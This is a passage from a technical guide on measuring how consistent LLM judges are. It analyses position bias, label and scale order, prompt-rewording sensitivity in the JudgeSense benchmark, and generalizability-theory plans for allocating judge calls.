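| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.188 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.038 |

Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 have nearly the same flip rate on MT-Bench but very different biases. They also differ in repeat agreement, with an alpha of 0.992 for Qwen and 0.888 for Minimax. If ties are rare and the two answers win about equally often, Minimax's alpha means that repeating a call changes about 5.6% of its verdicts. Order then accounts for about 12.5 points of Minimax's flip rate and almost all of Qwen's.

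Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeat agreement above 0.95 but also a published bias above 0.10. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox. They are right to point it out, since repeated calls alone would have made these two look like the best judges in the study.

However, the published bias figures for nine of the 17 judges are higher than their flip rates allow. Qwen's bias should be at most 0.095 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's at most 0.061, but the paper gives 0.192 and 0.125.

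The researchers measured flip rate and bias in separate runs, but differences between runs can explain only small discrepancies. A bias of 0.192 would require a flip rate of at least 38.4% for Qwen in the run that measured bias, twice the published figure. A judge with a repeat agreement of 0.992 does not change that much between runs on the same benchmark.

Ties could explain more. The judges could declare them, and the paper defines bias as the distance of "P(A wins)" from 0.5 without explaining how ties count. If the calculation drops ties, the bias can match the flip rate only when at least half of all calls are ties. That is implausible for Qwen, which agreed with the humans on 81% of the items where the humans had a preference. If a tie counts as a call that the answer shown first did not win, ties alone can create an apparent bias. A judge with no order effect that declares a tie on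 20% of pairs would pick the answer shown first in 40% of calls and have a "bias" of 0.10. To reach 0.192 this way, Qwen would need ties in both orders on about 20% of pairs, and nearly all of its flips would have to count against the answer shown first.

A simpler explanation is that the figures are twice the bias as defined. If the software subtracted the second place's share of wins from the first place's share, the limit would be the whole flip rate, with or without ties. The data fit this well, since four judges exceed their flip rate but none by more than 0.006, which separate runs could easily produce. Confirming the explanation would require the individual verdicts. If it is right, the correct biases for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash are about 0.096 and 0.063, both below 0.10. The two judges would still be stable and have a strong preference for one place, since nearly all of their flips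 would go the same way.

The preference also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a published bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, and counted the cases in which it picked the same position in both orders. It picked the second position in 794 of these cases and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second position, by 273 cases to 27. Yagubyan reports the opposite preference for GPT-4o-mini, with "response A" winning on 21 of 29 questions, though "A" may refer to an answer there rather than a position. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned slightly toward the second position on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench. Testers therefore have to measure the bias on the items they plan to use.

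### Are close pairs more sensitive to order?

A judge that can hardly tell two answers apart should be easier to sway by order, and Shi and colleagues report that the difference in quality between the answers strongly affects consistency. But at least part of this relationship follows from how they measure that difference. They use the distance of a system's win rate from 50%, and they compute the win rate from the same verdicts they use to measure consistency. They count every inconsistent pair as a tie, so flips pull the win rate toward 50%. With a flip rate of 40%, the win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, so the measured quality gap cannot exceed 30 points, however much better one system is.

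Two other findings partly avoid this problem. Shi and colleagues also found more position bias on items where the 15 judges disagreed with one another. Norman and colleagues' figures for JudgeBench, where the correct answers are known independently, show higher flip rates for judges that get more items wrong. GPT-4o-mini, which was right on about two thirds of the items, flipped on 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were right on more than 95%, flipped on about 2%. A judge that is rarely wrong can't flip often, but a judge that is often wrong could still be consistent. To test the relationship directly, a researcher could use human votes to rate how close each pair is, then compare flip rates between close and clear pairs.

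### More than two answers

Three answers have six possible orders and five have 120, so testing every order soon becomes impractical. Rotation needs only as many calls as there are answers. With three answers, the orders are XYZ, YZX and ZXY, and each answer appears in each position once. Rotation mostly keeps the same neighbors together, so Y follows X in two of the three orders. Adding the reversed orders corrects this but doubles the number of calls.

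A judge without position bias should pick the option in each of k positions in 1/k of the calls. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) checked this on 15,000 rankings of five responses. The share of first ranks ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% across the five positions, compared with an expected 20%.

Flip rates for lists and pairs are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues count a list of three as consistent only if the same answer wins in all three orders. GPT-4o's consistency was 76% on pairs and 68% on lists, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 70% and 34%. Some drop is inevitable because three verdicts have to match instead of two. If a judge picks its usual winner 90% of the time in any order and otherwise always picks the same rival, two calls match 82% of the time but three match only 73% of the time. GPT-4o's drop is no larger than that, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's is clearly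 larger. Comparing the orders two at a time would make the figures comparable.

### The order of labels and scores

A judge that reads a single text can still have a position bias, because the instruction lists the possible verdicts in some order. Suppose 66% of texts pass when "pass" is listed first and 60% pass when "fail" is listed first. The judge picks the first label in 66% of calls in one order and 40% in the other, or 53% on average, so the position bias is 0.03. Here too, the bias cannot exceed half the flip rate.

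For a scale from 1 to 5, reversing the list costs one extra call per text but leaves the 3 in the middle. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, used ten orders, the five rotations of the scale and their reversals, so that each score stood in each place twice. A judge that ignores order will then pick each place 20% of the time, even if it gives most texts a 4. They tested six open models, and these are three of the results on SummEval:

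| Judge | Picked the first place | Picked the last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Scales with three or five points usually showed less bias than scales with two or nine. A change of temperature made no difference.

When a judge scores several criteria in one request, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Category order may matter just as much in classification. Padolsey reports that some models changed their label for an ambiguous item every time the category order or the prompt template changed, but this result does not separate the effect of order from that of wording.

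Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each prompt in two ways, first by their average scores over ten different orders and then by their scores from ten repeats of the usual order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts. Order probably did not cause all of these differences, because some answers were likely tied. At temperature 0, repeating the usual order nearly always gives the same whole number, so several answers will often share the top score, and averaging over different orders breaks those ties.

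Rotated scales such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 are useful for detecting a bias, but hardly anyone would use one in practice. If the prompt will always list the scale from 1 to 5, the flip rate under rotation overstates how much the judge's everyday scores will vary, though it is still evidence of how far those scores might depend on the layout.

### What the remedies cost and conceal

Telling the judge to ignore the order is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't work reliably. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this instruction reduced the bias by only 1%, while giving the judge worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced it by 34%. Padolsey found that warning the judge against position bias increased its preference for the second option by more than 5 points under one labeling scheme.

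The other remedies vary the order. Suppose that in the 200-pair example X comes from one system and Y from another, and that X wins 100 of the 164 consistent pairs:

| Method | Calls per pair | Result for X | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 1 | Wins 65% | The whole order effect |
| Y always first | 1 | Wins 53% | The whole order effect |
| Random order | 1 | Wins about 59% | Which verdicts depended on order |
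| Average of both orders | 2 | Wins 59% | Whether a half-win came from a flip |
| Tie on disagreement | 2 | Wins 50%, ties 18%, loses 32% | Whether a tie was a contradiction |

A fixed order can move X's result by 12 points, which is twice the position bias. Randomizing the order removes this distortion on average and needs no extra calls. It adds a little noise, with a standard deviation of three wins, or 1.5 percentage points, because each of the 36 order-dependent pairs is now decided at random. Zheng and colleagues describe random placement as the more aggressive approach and consider it effective at a large scale. It works well for comparing systems over many items, but the individual verdicts remain unreliable, and a training set built from them would include 36 preferences that depended on the random order.

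Averaging and calling a tie both require two calls, and they give X the same overall result if a tie counts as half a win. The results differ if the ties are discarded, because X then wins 100 of 164 pairs, or 61%. Calling a tie is better if people will act on individual verdicts, since it doesn't declare a winner when the judge's two verdicts disagree. With either method, logging both original verdicts preserves the flip rate and its direction without extra calls.

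When a judge gives scores, averaging over a few random orders is enough. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement, while repeating one order ten times at temperature 0 gave only 8% of it.

*DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference between the two strengths. An extra term for display order separates a system's strength from the advantage of its position. This can work with one call per pair if the order varies across pairs, but using a single term for each judge assumes that position has the same effect on every pair. If a judge's flips were split evenly, with 18 favoring the first position and 18 the second, its term would be near zero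 and would not reveal its 18% flip rate.

A judge that combines the verdicts from both orders needs a different test of self-agreement. Swapping the options only changes which of its two calls comes first, so its flip rate will be zero apart from repeat noise. A better test is to repeat the whole two-call procedure, compare the combined verdicts, and report how many ties come from the two calls contradicting each other.

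## Rewording the instruction

Rewording the instruction may change the decision the judge has to make, unlike swapping two answers, so most of the work in this test is writing and checking the wordings.

### Building a set of wordings

The tester should first state what the judge must decide in one sentence, such as "Does the article support every claim in the summary?" The easiest approach is then to keep the labels, their meanings and the required reply format fixed, and vary only the rest. For instance, the tester can turn a question into a command or move the criterion from the start of the instruction to the end. Adding a definition, a worked example or a request to reason step by step changes the judge's task, so it doesn't count as rewording.

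Bellibatlu and colleagues use a script to check every pair of wordings in JudgeSense, their benchmark. Both wordings must request the same set of answers, each answer must mean the same thing in both, and both must name the quality under judgment. The script also rejects near-duplicates, because replacing "Reply" with "Answer" hardly tests anything. These two wordings make a valid pair:

> Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.

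> Fact-check the statement below. Reply YES (correct) or NO (incorrect).

The reversed question from the early version of the benchmark fails the check:

> Does this response contain factual errors? Answer NO (accurate) or YES (has errors).

A judge that understands all three and makes no mistakes will reply as follows:

| Text | "Factually correct?" | "Fact-check" | "Contain factual errors?" |
|---|---|---|---|
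| Accurate | YES | YES | NO |
| Inaccurate | NO | NO | YES |

Five wordings make ten pairs, and four of those pairs include the reversed question. A script that compares raw replies would therefore record flips on about 40% of items even for a perfect judge. This explains why the early version found a flip rate near 37% for every judge, although the researchers have since withdrawn the underlying data. Inverting the replies to the reversed question before comparing them would remove the false contradictions, but the test would then partly measure how well the judge handles a reversed question.

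A script cannot confirm that two wordings mean the same thing. In the JudgeSense instructions for comparing two responses, the one to pick is described as the "better" response, the one "of higher quality" or the "stronger" one. A short, kind reply to a grieving user might well be better without being stronger.

People who did not write the wordings should therefore check them, since the writers already know what they meant. The tester can ask these reviewers whether any text could deserve one verdict under one wording and a different verdict under the other, and can mix in a few pairs that do differ in meaning to see whether the reviewers notice. For a stricter check, two groups of people can label the same borderline texts, each group using one wording. If their pass rates clearly differ, the wordings probably differ in meaning, and a judge that follows them faithfully should have different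 pass rates too. These checks have to happen before the judge runs, because a tester who has seen the results may be tempted to decide that the pairs with the most flips were never equivalent.

### How JudgeSense measures the effect

The current version of JudgeSense tests 25 judges from eight vendors on 880 items:

| Task | Items | What the judge decides | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 | Whether a statement is correct | YES, NO |
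| Coherence | 250 | How coherent a news summary is | 1 to 5 |
| Relevance | 250 | Which of two medical passages better fits a search query | A, B |
| Preference | 130 | Which of two chatbot responses is better | A, B |

The judge sees each item with two of the task's five wordings, twice per wording. In the relevance and preference tasks, the two texts also appear in both orders. The main measure, ΔJSS (the change in the "Judge Sensitivity Score"), is agreement across the two wordings minus agreement between repeated calls with the same wording.

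For a single item, let pₖ be the probability that the judge returns verdict k under one wording, and qₖ the probability under the other. If the calls are independent, then:

> agreement across wordings = Σ pₖqₖ
>
> repeat agreement, averaged over the two wordings = ½ Σ pₖ² + ½ Σ qₖ²

Since (pₖ − qₖ)² = pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ², subtracting repeat agreement from agreement across wordings gives:

> ΔJSS = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

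Suppose a judge passes a summary with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under another. The two wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Repeat agreement is 0.82 under the first wording and 0.58 under the second, or 0.70 on average. ΔJSS is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04, and the formula gives the same result, −½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04.

With two verdicts, the formula reduces to −(p − q)², the negative of the swap test's order effect. An average loss of 0.04 could mean that rewording moves every item's pass probability by 20 percentage points, or that it completely reverses the verdict on 4% of items and doesn't change the rest. At temperature 0, where most verdicts are the same on repeated calls, the second is usually closer to what happens.

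The expected value of ΔJSS cannot be positive, and it is zero only if both wordings produce identical probabilities on every item. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that testing against exactly zero therefore shows little except whether the sample was large enough. It is more useful to test whether the loss is large enough to matter.

The five-call layout already includes two calls under each wording, which allows four comparisons across wordings for each item. Averaging all four gives a more precise estimate than comparing calls 1 and 4 alone.

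### How much agreement the judges lost

Rewording lowered average agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Judges | Vendors | Mean loss | Standard error, judges grouped by vendor | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 6 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 8 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 7 | 0.045 | 0.012 | Not established |
| Relevance | 24 | 8 | 0.034 | 0.010 | Not established |

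Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Treating the judges as independent puts the losses on all four tasks significantly above 0.02, but it also makes the estimates look 1.4 to 1.6 times as precise as they are, because some of the judges are closely related. Three of them, for example, are different sizes of Qwen 3, from the same vendor and generation.

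The effect on the preference task narrowly misses the significance threshold, with a p-value of about 0.083 after correction for testing four tasks. The table lists 0.0416 and its caption describes that value as already corrected, but recalculating it from the mean and standard error gives about the same value without any correction. The corrected value fits the researchers' conclusion that the effect is not established.

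The losses on preference and relevance may not be negligible for the judges in the study. Resampling the source documents while keeping the judges fixed gave a 95% interval for relevance of 0.030 to 0.046, entirely above the threshold. The main uncertainty is whether judges from other vendors would lose as much. Only coherence would have cleared a threshold of 0.05.

The loss differed widely between judges. On coherence, it was 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were not reliably steadier. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factuality, and 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 on relevance. Many of these estimates are too imprecise to guide the choice of a judge, since 36 of the 87 usable combinations of judge and task had too little data to detect an effect of the size observed.

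### The effect of a wider scale

The average loss on coherence was about three times the loss on factuality, but coherence judges choose from five scores and factuality judges from two labels. With more options, a small change in the judge's assessment is more likely to change its answer.

To test this, Bellibatlu and colleagues regrouped the coherence scores as high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3). The average loss fell by 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest loss of the four tasks, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

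The result depends on where the scale is cut. If every change were a single point and the changes were spread evenly over the scale's four boundaries, only a quarter would cross the line between 3 and 4, and the loss would fall to about 0.045. The actual loss was higher, which suggests that many changes happened near that line. A cut between 2 and 3 might have removed more of the loss.

Most of the changes seem to have been small. Across all 25 judges, the median quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.820 and the median exact agreement was 0.760. The researchers interpret the gap between them as the share of disagreement that came from one-point changes. This is wrong because only kappa is corrected for chance. Counting one-point and larger changes separately would give that share directly.

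Using fewer labels can hide a judge's instability without reducing it. If rewording lowers a judge's probability of answering "YES" from 0.95 to 0.60, it still answers "YES" at temperature 0, and the test records no loss. On a five-point scale, the same change might turn a 5 into a 4. The small loss on relevance could therefore mean that judges are good at comparing passages, or that a choice between A and B hides most of the change.

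The tester should measure agreement on the verdict that people will use. If a company publishes every summary that scores at least 4, the tester should measure how often rewording moves a summary across that threshold. If the company ranks systems by their average scores, one-point changes elsewhere on the scale matter too.

### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive

A judge that decides by tossing a coin has a ΔJSS of zero. Its verdicts agree half the time both across wordings and when the wording stays the same, and ΔJSS is the difference between these two rates.

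Randomness can also hide the effect of a rewording. Suppose a judge that replies with a single word, "pass" or "fail", gives "pass" a 60% probability under one wording and 40% under the other. At temperature 0, it always passes the item under the first wording and always fails it under the second, so agreement is 1 on repeats and 0 across wordings, a loss of 1. At temperature 1, agreement is 0.52 on repeats and 0.48 across wordings, so the loss is only 0.04, even though the rewording has the same influence on the model.

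For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret ΔJSS where repeat agreement is below 0.90. This excluded 11 combinations of judge and task, six of them on coherence. Their examples are the judges with the largest and smallest losses on coherence: Llama 3.1 8B, which had perfect repeat agreement, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had 0.902.

This comparison is weak evidence for their explanation. With two labels, a judge with repeat agreement R can lose at most 2R − 1 in agreement when the instruction is reworded, which is 0.80 when R is 0.90. With five scores the limit is higher. Gemini's agreement could therefore have fallen much further, and Gemini may be less sensitive to wording.

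The agent harness provides better evidence, because the researchers ran the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same items and wordings both directly and through the harness:

| Task | Route | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Direct | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| | Harness | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.010 |
| Coherence | Direct | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
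| | Harness | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.124 |
| Relevance | Direct | 0.990 | 0.930 | 0.058 |
| | Harness | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.029 |
| Preference | Direct | 0.965 | 0.896 | 0.081 |
| | Harness | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.012 |

(For preference with direct calls, subtracting the two agreement figures gives 0.069, not 0.081. The researchers may have calculated them over slightly different sets of items.)

On every task, the loss is smaller through the harness, but the judge is less consistent. On coherence, 21% of scores changed between wordings with direct calls and 44% changed through the harness. Repeat noise accounted for almost none of the 21%, but for 32 points of the 44%. A reader who saw only the loss would conclude that the harness had made the judge more consistent, so a report should always include both agreement figures with the loss.

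The cause of the extra noise is unclear. The researchers could not set the temperature in the harness, and it sent the items in batches. Either could have made the scores vary more. The researchers ruled out missing answers, unreadable replies and accidental differences between repeated prompts. When they ran later versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus through the harness, repeat agreement was 0.970 and 0.990 on factuality but 0.616 and 0.848 on coherence. Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest that the harness amplifies uncertainty already present in close decisions. That is plausible, but testing three models from one vendor on two tasks is not enough to establish it.

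### Unchecked wordings and a withdrawn version

No person or model independently checked the 40 pairs of wordings in the current version of JudgeSense. The script's four checks are the only safeguard, and JudgeSense states that equivalence is an assumption. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from real differences in meaning. This concern is strongest for preference, because of words like "better" and "stronger". It is weakest for coherence, where every wording defines the ends of the scale in the same way and asks only for a number. Coherence also had the largest loss, and that result is more credible because its wordings are the closest in meaning.

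The study also includes no OpenAI judge. The researchers had planned to reach the GPT models through a subscription harness, but it would not have let them declare the model's settings. They dropped two open OpenAI models because the free service was too slow. The judges tested are mostly small or mid-sized, and all the texts and instructions are in English. Even for these judges, the figures measure sensitivity only to the wordings used, and more varied wordings could produce larger losses.

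Readers may also come across results from earlier versions. The first covered 13 judges and 500 pairs, and it reported agreement across wordings without subtracting repeat noise. Besides the reversed factuality question, it had a serious problem with the two tasks that ask for a choice. Twelve of the 13 judges answered "A" on every preference item, which the researchers attributed to position bias because it persisted after they swapped the order of half of the pairs. In the rebuilt benchmark, however, no judge answered "A" more than 60% of the time on either task, including several models that had always answered "A" before. A fault in the original test is therefore a more likely explanation than position bias.

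In the first version, Bellibatlu and colleagues also concluded that the largest and newest models were not the most consistent. They no longer make any claim about newer models, because the effect of a model's age can't be separated from the effects of its vendor, size and training. In a later version with three Anthropic judges, they concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They withdrew that conclusion too when they found that judges from other vendors differed much more. Citations that mention 13 judges or three judges refer to superseded results.

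The rebuild had its own faults before release. One let the same response count as correct in one comparison and incorrect in another, so a consistent judge was marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items. The researchers found such errors by testing scripts that choose without interpreting the text, such as one that always picks the longer response, and by looking for patterns that revealed the correct answers. Any tester can run the same checks in a few minutes.

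### A larger estimate from a smaller study

Yagubyan reports a much larger effect. Two judges each compared ten pairs of answers under two prompts, with 20 calls for each combination of judge, pair and prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-pair combinations (25%). On JudgeSense's preference task, which also asks for the better of two chatbot answers, the average loss was 4.5 percentage points.

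The prompts explain some of the difference. One of Yagubyan's two prompts began by calling the judge impartial, while the other asked it to be fair and unbiased and added step-by-step instructions. Yagubyan calls them semantically equivalent, but the added steps could change how the judge reaches its verdict. The 25% therefore measures the combined effect of the new wording and the added steps.

Repeat noise is also part of the 25%. Yagubyan did not compare two majorities of 20 calls under the same prompt. If a judge picks one answer in 55% of calls, two such majorities will differ about half of the time. If four of the 20 cases were that close, about two majorities would change even with the same prompt.

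The items also differed. Yagubyan's answers were closely matched, whereas JudgeSense kept only pairs on which human voters had a clear preference, and the vote was unanimous for about three quarters of them. So judges probably lose more than 4.5 points on closer pairs. Yagubyan's figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only 20 cases. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%, and even that assumes the cases are independent, although both judges saw the same ten questions.

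### Could the scoring method be to blame?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to wording reported for language models comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt for each. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and ignores what it would have written. For open questions, a script looks for the expected text and may reject a correct answer that is worded differently. If a new prompt changes how the model phrases its answers, the measured accuracy can fall even though the answers are just as good.

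Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When an AI judge compared the model's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's figures, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 0.017.) For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings produced by different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a script that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's, so a well-designed script can also solve the problem.

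This is convincing evidence that poor scoring can exaggerate the effect of wording on average accuracy. But individual answers can change while the average stays stable, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of questions and mixed on the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they were mixed on 48%. The researchers interpret these results as showing that the prompt has minimal impact, which may be true of a benchmark score but not of the answer to a particular question.

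The study also varied the prompts given to the models being tested, not the instruction given to the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it, which is easier than rating coherence. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge, but this doesn't show how either judge would respond to a reworded instruction.

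The objection still applies to the parser that reads a judge's verdicts. JudgeSense counts a malformed reply as a disagreement, so a wording that produces more of them increases the loss even if the judge's underlying judgment stays the same. If a judge always gives a readable "pass" under one wording but an unreadable reply in a fifth of calls under the other, the loss is 0.02, exactly the researchers' threshold. A tester can check for this by recalculating the loss only on items where every reply was readable, and reporting how many items that removes. Parsing errors cannot explain all of the losses in JudgeSense, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had a loss of 0.124 on coherence in the agent harness, where all of its replies were readable.

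## Separating the sources of disagreement

Comparing calls in pairs shows how much each perturbation changes the verdicts, but not how best to use a fixed number of calls. With five calls per item, a tester could send the same request five times or send five different wordings once each. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, can predict which plan gives the more reliable score. It splits the variance of the scores by source, then calculates how much variance from each source would remain under another plan.

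### Four kinds of variation

Suppose a judge scores many summaries under several wordings, with repeated calls for each wording. Every score is then the overall average plus four deviations:

> score = average + item + wording + item-by-wording + re-roll

The item deviation reflects how the judge rates this summary compared with others, which is what the tester wants to measure. The wording deviation is how much an instruction makes the judge stricter or more lenient on all summaries. The item-by-wording deviation is the instruction's extra effect on a particular summary. For example, an instruction that asks about "organization" might lower the scores of rambling summaries without changing the others. The re-roll deviation is how much the score still varies when the same request is repeated.

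If the deviations are unrelated, their variances add up. Take variances of 0.60 for items, 0.03 for wording, 0.12 for item-by-wording and 0.25 for re-rolls, a total of 1.00. A tester can work these out from pairs of scores, because the mean squared difference between two scores is twice the variance of everything they don't share:

| Pair of calls | Mean squared difference | Twice the variance of |
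|---|---|---|
| Same item, same wording | 0.50 | re-rolls |
| Same item, different wordings | 0.80 | re-rolls, wording, item-by-wording |
| Different items, same wording | 1.94 | re-rolls, items, item-by-wording |
| Different items, different wordings | 2.00 | all four |

The re-roll variance is 0.25, half of the first row. The wording variance is 0.03, half the gap between the last two rows, and the item variance is 0.60, half the gap between the second row and the last. The remaining 0.12 is item-by-wording variance. Standard analysis-of-variance software gives the same estimates when every item goes through every condition equally often.

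The five-call layout has two calls under each of two wordings, so it provides all the necessary pairs, but two wordings give only a very rough estimate of how much wordings vary in general. Without re-rolls, the item-by-wording and re-roll variances can't be separated, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out. The tester would know only their sum, 0.37, which is enough to predict the effect of adding wordings but not of repeating one.

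### Predicting other call plans

Averaging several calls reduces each source of error according to how many independent draws of it the plan contains. With w wordings and r calls under each wording, the formula is:

> dependability = items / (items + wording/w + item-by-wording/w + re-rolls/(w × r))

Here "items", "wording" and so on stand for the variance from each source. Dependability is the share of the variance in the averaged scores that comes from the items.

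| Plan | Calls per item | Error variance | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, once | 1 | 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.40 | 0.60/1.00 = 0.60 |
| One wording, five times | 5 | 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 |
| Five wordings, once each | 5 | 0.006 + 0.024 + 0.05 = 0.08 | 0.60/0.68 = 0.88 |
| Five wordings, twice each | 10 | 0.006 + 0.024 + 0.025 = 0.055 | 0.60/0.655 = 0.92 |
| Ten wordings, once each | 10 | 0.003 + 0.012 + 0.025 = 0.04 | 0.60/0.64 = 0.94 |

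Five wordings work better than five re-rolls of one wording, for the same number of calls, because each call under a new wording also draws new re-roll noise. Repeating one wording never removes the 0.15 that depends on the wording, so even unlimited re-rolls would only reach 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

If only the ranking of the items matters, the tester can leave out the wording variance, because a wording that lowers every score equally doesn't change the ranking. The chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab uses the resulting relative coefficient, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines both this coefficient and the one that includes the wording variance. In the example, leaving the variance out raises the coefficient for five wordings only from 0.88 to 0.89, but the difference would be large if some wordings were much stricter than others.

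The same method extends to other conditions, such as option order or the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses it to divide a budget between items, wordings and repeats. In its applications, the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance, while temperature and further repeats mattered much less.

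The calculation also depends on what the scores are for. In the example, the tester wants to distinguish one summary from another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) instead measures the systems that wrote the texts. If a judge favors one system's style, adding items won't remove that error, but adding judges will reduce it. High dependability for individual items therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking of systems.

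### When the wordings are a fixed set

The formula treats the wordings as a sample from all the wordings the tester might have used. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explicitly treat writing tasks and raters as samples because they want conclusions about other tasks and raters, but they treat the two types of task as fixed because every version of the test will contain both.

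A company that will only ever use one wording can treat it as fixed. The wording's strictness is then a constant, and the item-by-wording variance becomes part of what the judge consistently measures. One call has a reliability of (0.60 + 0.12)/(0.72 + 0.25) = 0.74, and five re-rolls reach 0.72/0.77 = 0.94. A fixed set of five wordings, used once each, reaches 0.93, so spreading the calls across wordings no longer helps. These higher figures support the narrower claim that the same instruction would produce much the same scores again, but don't show that another team's wording of the criterion would.

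*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot in which a judge gave 20 responses the same scores in two runs, so its reliability over repeats was 1.000. In simulations with three phrasings, a judge whose scores did not vary when the same prompt was repeated had an average dependability of only 0.865, because score differences between phrasings counted as error.

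Treating wordings as a sample is reasonable only if they resemble the ones people would use. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three families of prompts as a sample of common strategies, but one of them calls for step-by-step reasoning, which changes the judge's task. Variation among three deliberately different strategies is a poor guide to variation among ordinary paraphrases.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

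To apply these formulas to a pass/fail judge, the tester can count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The squared difference between two verdicts is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a mean squared difference is a flip rate. If the judge passes half of the items, the total variance is 0.25. If that variance splits in the same proportions as before, 12.5% of verdicts flip on re-rolls and 20% flip between wordings. Two verdicts on different items under different wordings differ 50% of the time, so the dependability of one call is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60.

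Calculating the dependability of a single call is almost the same as calculating Scott's pi between wordings, so a tester who has computed pi has already estimated dependability. Both measures are weak when one label is rare, because there is then little variance between items to detect.

The sources of variation are harder to separate for verdicts than for scores. Like repeat agreement, the re-roll variance depends on how many close cases the sample contains. A wording that makes the judge slightly stricter on every item changes the verdict only on borderline ones, so part of its effect shows up as item-by-wording variance.

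Averaging several yes-or-no verdicts gives the share of passes, and the formula predicts how dependable that share is. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* explains that the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how often the calls split evenly and whether they lean toward the correct answer, so the formula does not predict it.

### A bias that every call shares

Only differences between calls can count as error in this analysis. If a judge gives every summary one point too few under every wording, none of the variances changes. If it prefers long summaries under every wording, that preference adds to the item variance. Suppose 0.20 of the 0.60 item variance comes from length and is unrelated to quality. Five wordings still give a dependability of 0.88, but only 0.40/0.68 = 59% of the variance in the averaged scores reflects quality.

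Some biases show up as measurable variance when a tester varies the condition behind them, as position bias does when the options are swapped. But a preference for length will show up only if the tester changes the length of the texts, or compares the judge's scores with those of humans or other judges that don't share the preference.

### Twelve judges score essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared judges with one another and with humans in a pre-registered audit of essay scoring. Of the 2,377 student essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay. Twelve judges scored every Portuguese essay three times at temperature 0.7, with no room in the reply for an explanation. The provider then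 cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4, so only 11 judges scored the English essays.

The variance of the Portuguese scores split as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
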